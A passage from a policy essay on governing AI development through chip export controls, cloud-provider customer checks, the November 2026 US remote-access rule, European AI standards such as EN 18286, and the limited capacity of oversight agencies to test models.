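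Registries raise privacy concerns because an oppressive government could use them to find out who owns powerful computers. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale computing and periodically reviewing the list of controlled chips. A registry of data-centre chips, combined with location checks and inspections, would avoid most of these problems, but it would not help with a buyer the government had approved by mistake.

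### Would controlling AI mean controlling all computing?

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, thinks this approach misunderstands the technology. In *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024), he argues that what people call AI is a set of applications of a global system of devices, networks, data and software, and he finds no clear line between governing AI and governing that system. In *It's Just Distributed Computing*, he examines five proposals for governing AI and concludes that carrying them out would require "total control of distributed computing". He thinks such control would restrict free expression and competition, and that no state has enough authority to exercise it. He would regulate particular applications of machine learning instead.

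Supporters of chip controls answer that the controls need to cover only a small class of chips. Training Grok 4 took the equivalent of about 161,000 H100 chips running for 90 days, and nobody assembles that much computing power from office computers. Governments can therefore control who trains the largest models while leaving nearly all the world's computers unrestricted.

In practice, the controls also cover some consumer hardware. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 5,300, which puts it in the same category as the H100, so exporting it to China requires a licence. This is still far from total control of computing, and the reply to Mueller is sound for the largest training runs.

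Controls on advanced chips would fail if dangerous capabilities no longer required large training runs. Suppose a capability takes 10²⁵ FLOP today and better methods cut that by a factor of three each year. After about five and a half years it would take 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, which is what volunteers, mostly with consumer graphics cards, used to train Pluralis-8B. People could then use low-communication training to develop the capability on hardware that no export control is designed to track. The controls would also fail if China or anyone else began to produce advanced chips in large numbers, because they work only for those who control the chips' makers.

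Chip controls are already a poor way to stop people from using a dangerous model that has been published and runs on a single graphics card. To stop them, a government would have to monitor home computers, which is very close to what Mueller warns about.

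## Control over rented computing power

Most developers rent their chips from cloud providers, so a government can reach developers through those providers. This route becomes more important as the number of developers grows. If a thousand start-ups rent from ten providers, officials can find out who is using large amounts of compute by asking ten companies.

A provider can cut a customer off halfway through a training run, whereas a chip seller has little control over a buyer after delivery. In principle, a government could let providers rent large clusters only to developers that have tested their previous models.

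### What a provider knows

Providers usually know more about who their customers are than about what they are doing.

| What a provider can observe | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|
| Name, address and company documents | Who ultimately owns or controls the customer |
| Payments | Whether somebody else supplied the money |
| Type and number of chips, and hours of use | Whether the customer is training a model or running one |
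| Amount and timing of network traffic | What the traffic contains, if the customer encrypts it |
| Power use and chip activity | What the finished model is for |

Tan (2026) writes in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that cloud providers generally say they don't monitor customers' work, partly to protect privacy, although they have the technical means to do so. A hospital or bank would hesitate to use a provider that monitored its work. Monitoring would also often fail to reveal what a model is for, since chips do much the same arithmetic whatever its purpose.

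### Checking a customer

Suppose a company registered in Singapore asks to rent 1,000 H100s for six months. A thorough know-your-customer check would go roughly like this:

1. The provider collects the company's name, address, contact details and means of payment.
2. It compares them with independent records, such as the official company register.
3. It traces the company's ownership up to the ultimate parent, which might turn out to be in Shanghai.
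4. It looks for the company, its parent and its directors on sanctions and export-control lists.
5. It asks what the chips are for and considers whether the answer makes sense. A two-person travel website has no obvious use for 1,000 H100s.
6. It accepts the customer, refuses, or applies for a licence, and keeps a record of its reasons.
7. It checks again if the company changes owner or its use of chips suddenly jumps.

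The third step is the hardest. Tan points out that anonymous shell companies can hide a customer's owners and virtual private networks can hide where its staff log in from. Banks have run checks like these for decades, and money launderers still get past them.

The United States first planned such checks for cloud services because hackers were renting American servers under false names. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make American providers identify their foreign customers. President Biden's 2023 order added a duty to report foreign customers who trained large models that might help with hacking.

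Commerce combined the two in a rule it proposed in January 2024. The rule would have required providers to verify foreign customers' identities, record the internet addresses they connected from, make foreign resellers do the same, and report covered training runs within 15 days. Commerce had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the 2023 order a year later.

Know-your-customer checks have since returned through export law. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security made them a condition of licences to sell H200 chips to China. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act the same month. The bill would not itself set up a system for such checks, but implementing it would probably require one, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*.

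### Is this customer training a large model?

A provider can estimate a customer's compute from its own billing records. Suppose a customer rents 4,000 H100s for 75 days, or 1,800 hours. If the chips achieve 40% of their peak speed, each does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, and the total is

4,000 × 1,800 × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

That is just over the EU's threshold for models with systemic risk. But the provider knows only the first two numbers for certain. At 30% of peak speed, the total would be 7.8 × 10²⁴, below the threshold.

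The customer may not be training a large model, since other uses of the same chips would produce the same bill. The customer could use them to answer questions with a model the size of Moonshot's K2, handling about 2.1 trillion tokens a day, a twentieth of what Fireworks processes. Or a research company could use them to train 21 separate models, each with as much compute as Covenant-72B.

A provider can partly infer from the timing of a customer's chip use whether the customer is training a model or running one. A single large training run tends to keep every chip busy day and night, with bursts of traffic as the chips share results, while a chatbot is busiest when its users are awake. But a company that uses a model to write training data overnight, every night, will also keep its chips steadily busy. The provider can therefore use timing to decide which customers to ask about their work,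 but not to establish that one of them has crossed a legal threshold.

A cloud provider can miss a customer who has crossed a regulatory threshold for computing use. If the customer rents 1,000 chips from each of four providers, each provider will calculate about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and see nothing unusual, although the total is about 10²⁵ FLOP.

### Chinese companies that rented what they couldn't buy

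The first American controls on AI chips, in October 2022, did not cover rentals. CSIS's *Addressing Gaps in U.S. Export Controls* describes an early result, in which the Chinese company iFlytek could not buy Nvidia's A100 chips but could rent access to them through third parties. This was legal under the Commerce Department's 2009 decision on cloud computing.

Such rentals later became very large. Tan lists several, including Alibaba's and ByteDance's use of data centres in Southeast Asia to train their latest language models. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200 chips through a Japanese provider. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

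INF Tech, a little-known start-up, legally rented 2,300 chips. If they were B200s, they were equivalent to about 5,200 H100s and could have supplied, in 33 days, all the compute used to train Kimi K2.5, one of the best open-weight models of early 2026. Tan reports an argument that the case matters little because 2,300 chips are enough to fine-tune a frontier model but orders of magnitude too few to train one. That is roughly true only of the very largest training runs.

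Nvidia stopped supplying the Singapore company Megaspeed in 2025. Megaspeed rents computing power to Chinese companies from chips in Southeast Asian data centres, including some in Malaysia, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. At $40,000 a chip, including a share of the server's price, that would pay for 300,000 chips.

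The investigation into Megaspeed concerns chips that may have gone to China. If the company kept every chip in Malaysia and rented them all to Chinese developers, investigators would find no smuggled chips, yet those developers could have trained much the same models without anyone breaking American law.

The abandoned Diffusion Rule would have closed most of this gap by approving foreign data centres individually. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* found that only much smaller quantities could still have evaded the controls, but that the compliance burden would have been heavy.

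### The rule of 19 November 2026

The new rule leaves the 2009 decision partly in place, because it doesn't declare that renting out a chip is an export. Instead, it requires a licence to supply the chip if the supplier knows that a data centre will use it to serve certain customers. In American export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller can't avoid the requirement by not asking how the chip will be used.

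These customers are companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or Cuba. ByteDance's subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese under this test, but an American company's office in Shanghai does not.

A licence is necessary only for "significant" computing power, which Morrison Foerster explains means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. Dividing by each chip's score gives a threshold of roughly

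12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s, or 12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 B200s.

At 40% of peak speed, 760 H100s would take about seven months to match Kimi K2.5's training compute and just over a year to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. A threshold of 760 H100s is therefore low enough to restrict a serious developer but high enough not to affect most fine-tuning. INF Tech's cluster would have been about seven times the threshold.

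The number looks somewhat arbitrary. Under the Diffusion Rule, a single recipient could get up to 26.9 million units a year through an exception for amounts too low to present significant security risks, according to Faegre Drinker (2025). That exception did not cover Chinese companies, so the two figures had different purposes, but officials have now called less than half as much computing power "significant".

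A data centre may also need a licence after the chips have been delivered. If a data centre in Malaysia buys chips for local customers and later starts renting a significant amount to ByteDance, its owner or operator must apply for one. Data centres that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or the Bureau of Industry and Security may restrict their future imports. Officials will consider applications case by case.

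Existing operators have some reason to feel misled. In its May guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had told bona fide data centre operators that it was not requiring them to stop their ongoing operations. Morrison Foerster considers some of the new rule's claims about the legality of earlier rentals contestable.

The rule separately requires a licence for chips going to Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries, whoever the final users are. American companies are excluded from this requirement, but the exclusion depends on reports from the supplier, which Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, says are monthly. The rule on Chinese customers still applies to American companies, so Microsoft could equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence but could not then rent 1,000 of its H100s to ByteDance.

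The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what shoppers and social-media users see. The purpose of the work therefore matters legally, but it is the hardest thing for a provider to observe. Tencent runs social media and also trains language models. Its Japanese provider would need to know which of these Tencent was using the 15,000 B200s for, and Tencent could move chips from one to the other overnight.

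Commerce issued the rule without the usual prior public consultation and is taking comments until 19 January 2027. According to Stan, Commerce said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the text, and a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations responded that he had never seen the bureau issue a rule it had not written. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the end of a loophole that China had exploited for years, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

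The rule's early effects seem substantial. AIAIAI.FYI reported on 5 December that SemiAnalysis had tracked $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the rule, and Moonshot's abandoned deal in Indonesia fits the same pattern. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Nvidia had already told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. As the main supplier of chips, Nvidia can regulate these providers almost as a government would, although a provider could comply and still earn 49% of its revenue from Chinese developers.

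### Developers the rule can miss

A Chinese developer could try renting computing power inside the United States. Chips that an American company buys and uses at home are never exported, so export rules largely do not apply to them. Tan thinks Chinese companies have mostly avoided American data centres because the US government can monitor them more easily there. The Remote Access Security Act would cover American and foreign data centres, but IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* warns that the Senate's version defines cloud services too narrowly.

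Developers could also split their rentals among providers. The rule adds together "linked" data centres that share resources and balance work between them as a unified whole. This clearly covers one provider with several buildings, but less clearly covers five unrelated providers that share only a customer. A developer renting 750 H100s from each would have 3,750, enough to match K2.5's training compute in about 46 days if the chips worked as efficiently as in one place. It would need low-communication training, which would lose some quality, but the rule gives it a reason to accept that loss.

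The work of running a finished model is easier to divide than the work of training one, because each copy can answer its own users without contacting the others. A data centre with 760 H100 chips could hold about 42 copies of Kimi K3. SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese laboratories may train their models at home and serve them from abroad.

Smaller cloud companies are harder to supervise because there are more of them and they have fewer people to check customers. Some may also depend on a few large tenants they can't afford to lose. The rule covers indirect access, including through resellers, but each additional company in the chain makes the final user harder to identify. Tan notes that GAO found the export-control bureau already overstretched by checks on hardware alone.

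If a cloud backed by a foreign government uses Nvidia chips, the US government can threaten to withhold the next shipment. If it uses Huawei chips, the US government has almost no influence over whom the cloud serves. The government backing the cloud may have a great deal of influence, though, and could impose whatever checks it likes. Renting from a national cloud can therefore move control from one government to another without reducing it.

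No outside provider checks a developer that owns its hardware. Google, for example, is both a cloud provider and one of the leading developers, and it is unlikely to restrict its own access to computing power. Governments have to deal with such companies directly.

At the other extreme, marketplaces such as Vast.ai let people rent out spare graphics cards to strangers. Reaching 12 million units would take more than 2,200 of Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming cards, and nobody is likely to train a frontier model that way soon. But the fine-tuning job that takes one H100 six days would be an ordinary order there. A rule strict enough to catch that job would also cover students, small businesses and people who make animated films at home.

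Control over rented computing power works best on developers that need hundreds or thousands of chips, own few themselves and can't easily divide their work. Many ambitious new laboratories fit that description, but most makers of derivative models don't.

### Costs and objections

Know-your-customer duties may strengthen the largest cloud companies, because much of the cost is fixed. If a compliance team costs $2 million a year, it takes 10% of the revenue of a provider that earns $20 million, but 0.01% for one that earns $20 billion. Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, tells companies to expect customer verification and documentation of individual transactions if the bill becomes law, and large providers already have departments for this work.

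The November rule also favours American providers directly. A Malaysian cloud company needs a licence for chips that Amazon, Microsoft or Google can send to their own data centres in Malaysia without one. If local companies lose business as a result, the US government will be able to supervise the market more easily, and the Malaysian government will have less influence over it.

The biggest providers also have a conflict of interest. They sell AI models or invest in companies that do, so a start-up that has to explain its training plans to its provider may be explaining them to a competitor. Officials could partly avoid this by having customers send sensitive details straight to the government. The threshold helps small providers, since one with fewer than 760 H100s and no linked sites can't exceed it.

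An older objection to identity checks is that people should be able to use computers anonymously. A journalist analysing leaked documents, for example, may have good reason to hide from her provider's government. Inspecting what customers run would be worse, because it could expose patient records or trade secrets. Supporters can reply that a journalist doesn't need 760 H100s, and that the November rule depends on where a company is headquartered, not on an individual's nationality. That reply will weaken if officials lower the threshold as training gets cheaper.

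 Much therefore depends on whether legislators fix the threshold in law or leave officials free to change it.

Tan warns that foreign data centres may turn to Chinese chips if American ones come with too much paperwork, and that Beijing may retaliate. In 2025, Beijing answered an expansion of American export controls with sweeping restrictions on rare earths, and China makes 93% of the world's magnets, which American weapons need. Governments in Southeast Asia may also resent American rules about whom their own companies can serve. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* adds that the Remote Access Security Act would probably hold back AI development in the United States.

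Supporters of rental controls answer that it makes no sense to forbid the sale of a chip to a company but allow its rental to the same company. They can also point out that Chinese suppliers have few AI chips to spare for export, so foreign data centres can't quickly switch to Chinese chips, though this argument holds only while the shortage lasts.

Tan also raises a drawback for the regulators themselves. American surveillance law lets the government collect intelligence on foreigners from American cloud providers, so Chinese developers who rent from them may reveal something about what they are building. If those developers move their training to data centres in China, American officials will find it harder to see how far they have got.

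## Technical standards and who gets to write them

Technical standards can influence developers whom no agency inspects. Someone who fine-tunes a model on one rented chip is too small a customer for any cloud provider to question, but they will probably save the result in a file format that other people's programs can open, and describe it under the headings a model-sharing site provides.

Under European law, a three-person company that sells software for ranking job applicants will soon need a quality management system, a documented set of procedures for designing, testing and correcting its product. The company could pay lawyers to work out what that requires, but it is usually cheaper to follow a published standard that the authorities already accept. A bank might refuse to buy the software without a certificate, even in a country where no law requires one. If the bank's other programs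 all exchange data in one format, the company will use that format too.

### Formal, harmonised and de facto standards

A formal standard comes from a recognised standards body that follows published procedures. A harmonised standard is a formal standard that a European body writes at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has cited it in the EU's *Official Journal*, firms that follow it are presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers. A de facto standard is a practice that most people in a field have adopted, whoever invented it.

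ISO/IEC 42001, which two international bodies published in December 2023, is a standard for managing AI within an organisation. A company that adopts it writes an AI policy, assesses its risks, chooses controls and can then pay an auditor for a certificate. Adoption is voluntary, so the standard's influence depends mostly on whether customers ask for the certificate.

The European Commission considered whether ISO/IEC 42001 could satisfy the AI Act's rules on quality management, but decided that the standard and the Act differed too much in their purpose and their definition of "risk". BSI (2026), the British standards body, which sells certification, compared the two and found that ISO/IEC 42001 has nothing on reporting serious incidents or communicating with authorities, and that it lets a company choose which data-management controls to apply.

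Europe wrote its own standard, EN 18286, for providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it the first standard in support of the AI Act. A company that follows it is presumed to comply with the Act, but an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate alone does not give a company that presumption.

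The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024, is a de facto standard for connecting AI models to outside tools, such as a calendar or a database. Without a shared protocol, connecting 10 AI applications to 20 tools could take 200 separate connectors. With one, each application and each tool needs to support the protocol only once, for a total of 30 implementations. OpenAI adopted MCP in March 2025 and Google soon followed, although no government had asked them to. In December 2025 Anthropic transferred MCP to a foundation it had set up with OpenAI and others, so a company's own design can later come under something like a formal standards body.

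These categories describe where a standard's authority comes from, not how hard the standard is to ignore. A company can legally sell a high-risk system in Europe without following EN 18286 if it proves compliance another way. No law requires a calendar program to support MCP, but popular AI assistants may be unable to use one that doesn't.

### How EN 18286 got its legal force

In May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), the Commission left out a third European body, ETSI, reportedly because it thought American and Chinese companies had become dominant there.

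CEN and CENELEC gave the work to JTC 21, a joint committee they set up in 2021. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reports that JTC 21 started the quality management standard in 2024. The committee also declined to develop two other key standards jointly with ISO and IEC because of "the specificities of the European context".

A working group of JTC 21 then wrote the draft. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers on the committee, where they explain the law but do not draft or vote. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards for the AI Act and found problems with their level of technical detail and with how they fitted together.

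The public enquiry on EN 18286 opened on 30 October 2025, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286*. Anyone could comment through a national standards body, and Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, counts 17 partner and liaison organisations that could also comment. The national bodies' formal vote closed on 11 June 2026, and CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July. It had no legal effect until 14 October, when the Commission's decision appeared in the *Official Journal*, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

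The whole process took nearly 41 months. For the first 29 months, until the enquiry, the public had no draft to comment on.

These standards mostly govern how companies work, not what their products may do. JTC 21's draft on risk management, for example, requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk "but does not specify acceptable risk levels", according to DIN, the German standards body. Two makers of hiring software could both follow it, one allowing a 2% difference in error rates between men and women and the other 10%. The standard would help a regulator find out what limit each had set, but it would have little influence on which product got built.

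### Missed deadlines and the digital omnibus

The Commission first wanted the standards by April 2025. After JTC 21 missed that date, the Commission extended the deadline to August 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated in October 2026), or to August 2026, according to slides from the Council of the EU. JTC 21 missed both dates. By October 2026 only EN 18286 had legal effect. The cybersecurity draft reached public enquiry in May and the risk management draft came out in June. A Luxembourg government list on Portail Qualité still shows both as under development, along with the standards on logging, transparency and human oversight.

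CEN and CENELEC had tried to speed up the work with emergency measures in October 2025. A small group would finish six late drafts, and a standard could skip the formal vote if its public enquiry went well. The target was the last quarter of 2026. ETUC reports that their technical board had also postponed new projects outside the Commission's request. Skipping the vote takes away the national bodies' last chance to object, and a small drafting group leaves out most of the committee.

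The law's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, when companies would have had almost no harmonised standards to follow. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the rules as part of a package of amendments called the digital omnibus. The European Union's resulting *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) appeared on 24 July 2026, nine days before the old deadline.

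The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring now apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than before. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028, a delay of one year. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says the EU only gave itself more time.

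The slow work of JTC 21, a committee of private associations, helped delay a law that elected legislators had passed. Some companies wanted a delay, but nobody has shown that any company slowed the work on purpose, and there are more ordinary explanations. Smith describes JTC 21 as one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory, working in some areas where no established practice exists. The Commission's Joint Research Centre found in 2024 that members often struggled to agree even on which standards to start and what they should cover. The Commission could have written its own "common specifications" to replace the missing standards, but in February 2026 it said it had no plans to.

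### Who takes part

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, searched the internet in late 2024 and found 143 people who said they were involved.

| Group | People found | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
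| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

More than half of the company representatives came from European firms, most of which had only one representative. Nearly a quarter came from American firms, including four each from Microsoft and IBM. The only Chinese firm was Huawei, with four. The search found nobody from Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot, whose open-weight models many other developers build on.

The European Commission cites a different count. In a questionnaire that JTC 21 sent its experts in March 2025, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half. How consultants were classified may explain part of the difference. If all 24 consultants in the campaigners' sample described themselves as independent, companies would make up only 38% of it. But consultants may have large technology companies as clients and do not have to disclose this.

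Counting participants also doesn't show how well they coordinate. A company with offices in several EU countries can join each country's standards body and send experts through all of them. One anonymous participant told Corporate Europe Observatory about seven people from different countries who voiced similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager.

The Commission replies that industry has the technical knowledge and will be the main user of the standards. It rejected the campaigners' proposal to apply the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups, saying they would exclude anyone who makes AI systems. That is a fair objection to those rules, but it doesn't explain why affiliations should be secret. The European Ombudsman took a similar view on 25 November in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), which found no maladministration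 and judged the Commission's review of finished standards meaningful, but encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more openness.

### Why more developers do not bring more voices

Thousands of new developers could in principle help write standards, but they would have to pay a national body's membership fee and attend meetings for years. ETUC reported in April 2025 that the work was heavy enough for JTC 21 to issue advice on managing stress.

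Most small firms stay away because taking part would cost each of them more than it would save. Suppose, for illustration, that following the committee properly costs €50,000 a year, and that a better standard would save each of a thousand small firms €2,000 a year. Together they would gain €2 million a year, but any firm that sent someone would lose €48,000. A large company that stands to save €10 million can send five people and still save far more than it spends. Doubling the number of small firms would double their combined gain, but each firm that sent someone would still lose €48,000.

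The usual remedy is to send a shared representative. Small Business Standards, an association that speaks for small firms, leads the working group that wrote EN 18286, which is an influential position. The EU funds much of this representation, giving Small Business Standards about €1.65 million a year and the main consumer, environmental and trade union bodies about €2.6 million between them. That money has to cover every kind of standard, not just AI.

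Small Business Standards may well represent the three-person maker of hiring software, but it is less obvious who represents a student or a volunteer group that publishes derivative models, since they may not be businesses. Reading the standards can also cost them money. DIN (2026) sells the German edition of EN 18286 from €149.80, even though the EU's highest court found an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards because they form part of EU law.

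### What changes when no single firm is in charge

JTC 21's delays fit the view that agreement takes longer with more participants, though some of the delay came from the subject being new. Compliance also gets harder to check as the number of providers grows, because an agency could read the files of ten providers but only a sample from ten thousand. Most providers of high-risk systems will assess their own compliance, so a regulator may not learn that a company ignored its own procedures until something goes wrong.

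The advantage is that no firm can impose its own practice alone. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies offer their internal policies as the starting text for a standard, because complying is easier when the rules resemble what they already do. According to Sebastian Hallensleben, then JTC 21's chair, global companies also wanted European standards to stay close to international ones. They didn't get this for quality management, because the Commission rejected the international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, and JTC 21 wrote a different one.

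Anthropic designed MCP alone, and its main rival adopted it four months later. But the first version had no standard way for a tool to check who was asking to use it, and Anthropic added one only in March 2025, after many developers had already built on the protocol. A committee with security specialists from several firms might have caught this earlier, but it might not have finished the protocol yet.

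However, Anthropic could not force MCP on anyone, because OpenAI and Google were big enough to promote their own protocols. That gave Anthropic a reason to keep MCP open and eventually to share control of it. A few strong rivals are enough to restrain a company in this way. Small developers benefit from that restraint, but they mostly adopt whatever protocol the large companies settle on.

### Standards that nobody commissioned

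Model-sharing sites set many of the working rules for open-weight development. People used to share weights in pickle, a format that can hide code that runs when someone opens the file. Hugging Face developed a safer format, safetensors, and made it the default in its widely used software. Most developers who switched did so because their tools made the change for them. A law requiring the same change would have been very hard to enforce against hundreds of thousands of uploaders.

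Hugging Face also gives uploaders a form for describing a model, with fields for its licence, training data and base model. But uploaders can leave most of it blank, including the base-model label that researchers use to trace derivatives. The company could also change the form at any time without consulting anyone.

Popular model families have a similar effect. In November 2023 the Chinese start-up 01.AI released Yi, a model with the same basic design as Meta's Llama but different names for a few internal parts. A user pointed out that existing Llama software would not load it properly, and the company agreed to restore the Llama names. Many hosts also accept requests in the format OpenAI designed for its own service, because customers can then switch without rewriting their programs. This makes it easier to leave OpenAI, so the spread of a company's format can weaken its control over customers.

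Licences can also set rules that have nothing to do with technical compatibility. Meta's licence for its later Llama models requires the name of any published derivative to start with "Llama", and forbids uses such as weapons development. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. A regulator might well want the public to know which model a product is built on, but Moonshot required this for its own reasons. Like the hosting clause in K3's licence, such terms mainly bind companies that are worth suing.

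### The European code and the American centre

No harmonised standards exist for general-purpose models, as opposed to high-risk systems, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any. It points developers to a voluntary code of practice instead. Following the code can help a developer show that it meets its duties under the AI Act but, unlike following a harmonised standard, brings no presumption of compliance.

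Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and about 1,000 participants, including companies, academics and campaigners, could comment on successive drafts. The experts began in September 2024 and published the code on 10 July 2025, two months late but far faster than JTC 21. They could move quickly because they wrote the text themselves and did not need everyone's agreement, which also made access to them valuable. Digital Watch's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code* reports that Corporate Europe Observatory and another campaign group, LobbyControl, alleged that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI had privileged access to the process. The US government opposed the code as harmful to innovation.

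By early August 2025 about two dozen companies had signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, France's Mistral and some small European firms. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty and measures that it said went beyond the AI Act. Meta reportedly had privileged access, so its refusal suggests that access did not get it everything it wanted. No major Chinese developer had signed. Alibaba and Meta, the two most-downloaded publishers of open-weight models, were therefore outside the code. The Act's duties still apply to them, but they have to show compliance in some other way.

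The American approach relies even less on law. When the Commerce Department turned the AI Safety Institute into CAISI in June 2025, it made the centre industry's main contact for testing and voluntary standards, and told it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. In early 2026 CAISI published draft advice on running benchmark tests and began an initiative on standards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves. CAISI wants industry to lead that work and build on open protocols. Nobody has to follow the results, but California's SB 53 gives such guidance some indirect weight by requiring the largest developers to explain how they take account of national and international standards.

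A small developer can read CAISI's guidance for free but has no particular reason to follow it. The code of practice doesn't cover most makers of derivative models, since few of them count as providers under the Commission's guidelines. CAISI has more influence when it tests an open-weight model, as it did with DeepSeek's V4 Pro, because a bad result may deter banks and government agencies from using it.

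Both institutions could reach small developers more reliably through the software those developers already use. If a popular fine-tuning program automatically ran CAISI's recommended tests or filled in the documentation specified in the European code, many people would produce test results or documentation without having read either document. However, users could switch the feature off, and the program's maintainers would decide whether to include it.

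## How oversight agencies can supervise many developers

Software could test thousands of models automatically, but officials would still have to decide which results to believe and how to respond to bad ones. Few officials do this work. The EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act against model developers, had 145 staff in July 2026, including 38 on its safety team and 34 on its compliance team, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Commission has asked for 38 more posts, subject to the 2027 EU budget. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* put the office's 2025 funding at €46.5 million and attributed its recruitment problems to low pay, slow procedures and pressure to represent every member state.

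Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff. The British government had backed it with £360 million by May, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), and promised another £120 million in October, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. But the institute has no regulatory power, and its researchers don't get information about how companies trained their top models.

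The American centre, CAISI, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and by August the centre had stopped publishing its reports. It has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, puts the cost of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year, so the centre's budget would pay for ten of them and leave nothing for compute. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) lists a planned increase from $11 million to $28 million in the 2027 fiscal year. Representative Jay Obernolte, who wants to establish the centre in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million,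 according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

### How many models an agency can test

Suppose an agency has 200 person-months a year for testing, and a full evaluation of one model takes 10. It can then test

200 ÷ 10 = 20 models a year.

A team the size of the AI Office's safety team could test 20 models a year if it spent a little under half its hours on testing. That would cover every model if five firms each released four a year, but only 4% of models if 500 developers each released one. Testing all 500 would take more than 400 full-time testers, or a method that needed only eight working days of staff time per model.

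More staff would help, but not enough. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) cites a recommendation that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Even if all 160 did nothing but full evaluations, they would finish only 192 a year.

Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for firm enforcement, told Soares that the AI Office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Concentrating on the leading providers is sensible for an office of this size, but the office also needs a less labour-intensive way to supervise the others.

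### Finding developers and choosing whom to examine

Other regulators have supervised large numbers of people and firms for decades. Many start with registration, which requires people to identify themselves before or soon after they begin an activity. The EU uses a form of registration for the most advanced AI models, whose developers must notify the European Commission.

Registration can work even for hobbyists. In December 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration required owners of small drones to register online for $5, and more than 600,000 did so in about a year. A court struck the rule down in 2017 because Congress had exempted model aircraft, and Congress restored it a few months later. With the registry, the agency could send owners safety advice and contact the owner of a recovered drone if it had a number on it. However, people who intend to misuse a drone are the least likely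 to register it, and the same would be true of AI models.

Once an agency has a list of models, it can test a sample of them. A random sample often misses rare problems. If 10 of the 500 models are dangerous and the agency tests 20 at random, it has about a 66% chance of finding none of the dangerous ones.

Risk-based sampling improves those odds by using a quick check to choose which models to evaluate fully. The agency might spend a tenth of a person-month on an automated check of each model, which uses 50 of its 200 person-months and leaves enough for 15 full evaluations. If the check ranks 8 of the 10 dangerous models among the 15 riskiest, the agency finds 8 instead of 0.4. The weakness is that a developer who knows what the check contains can train a model to pass it.

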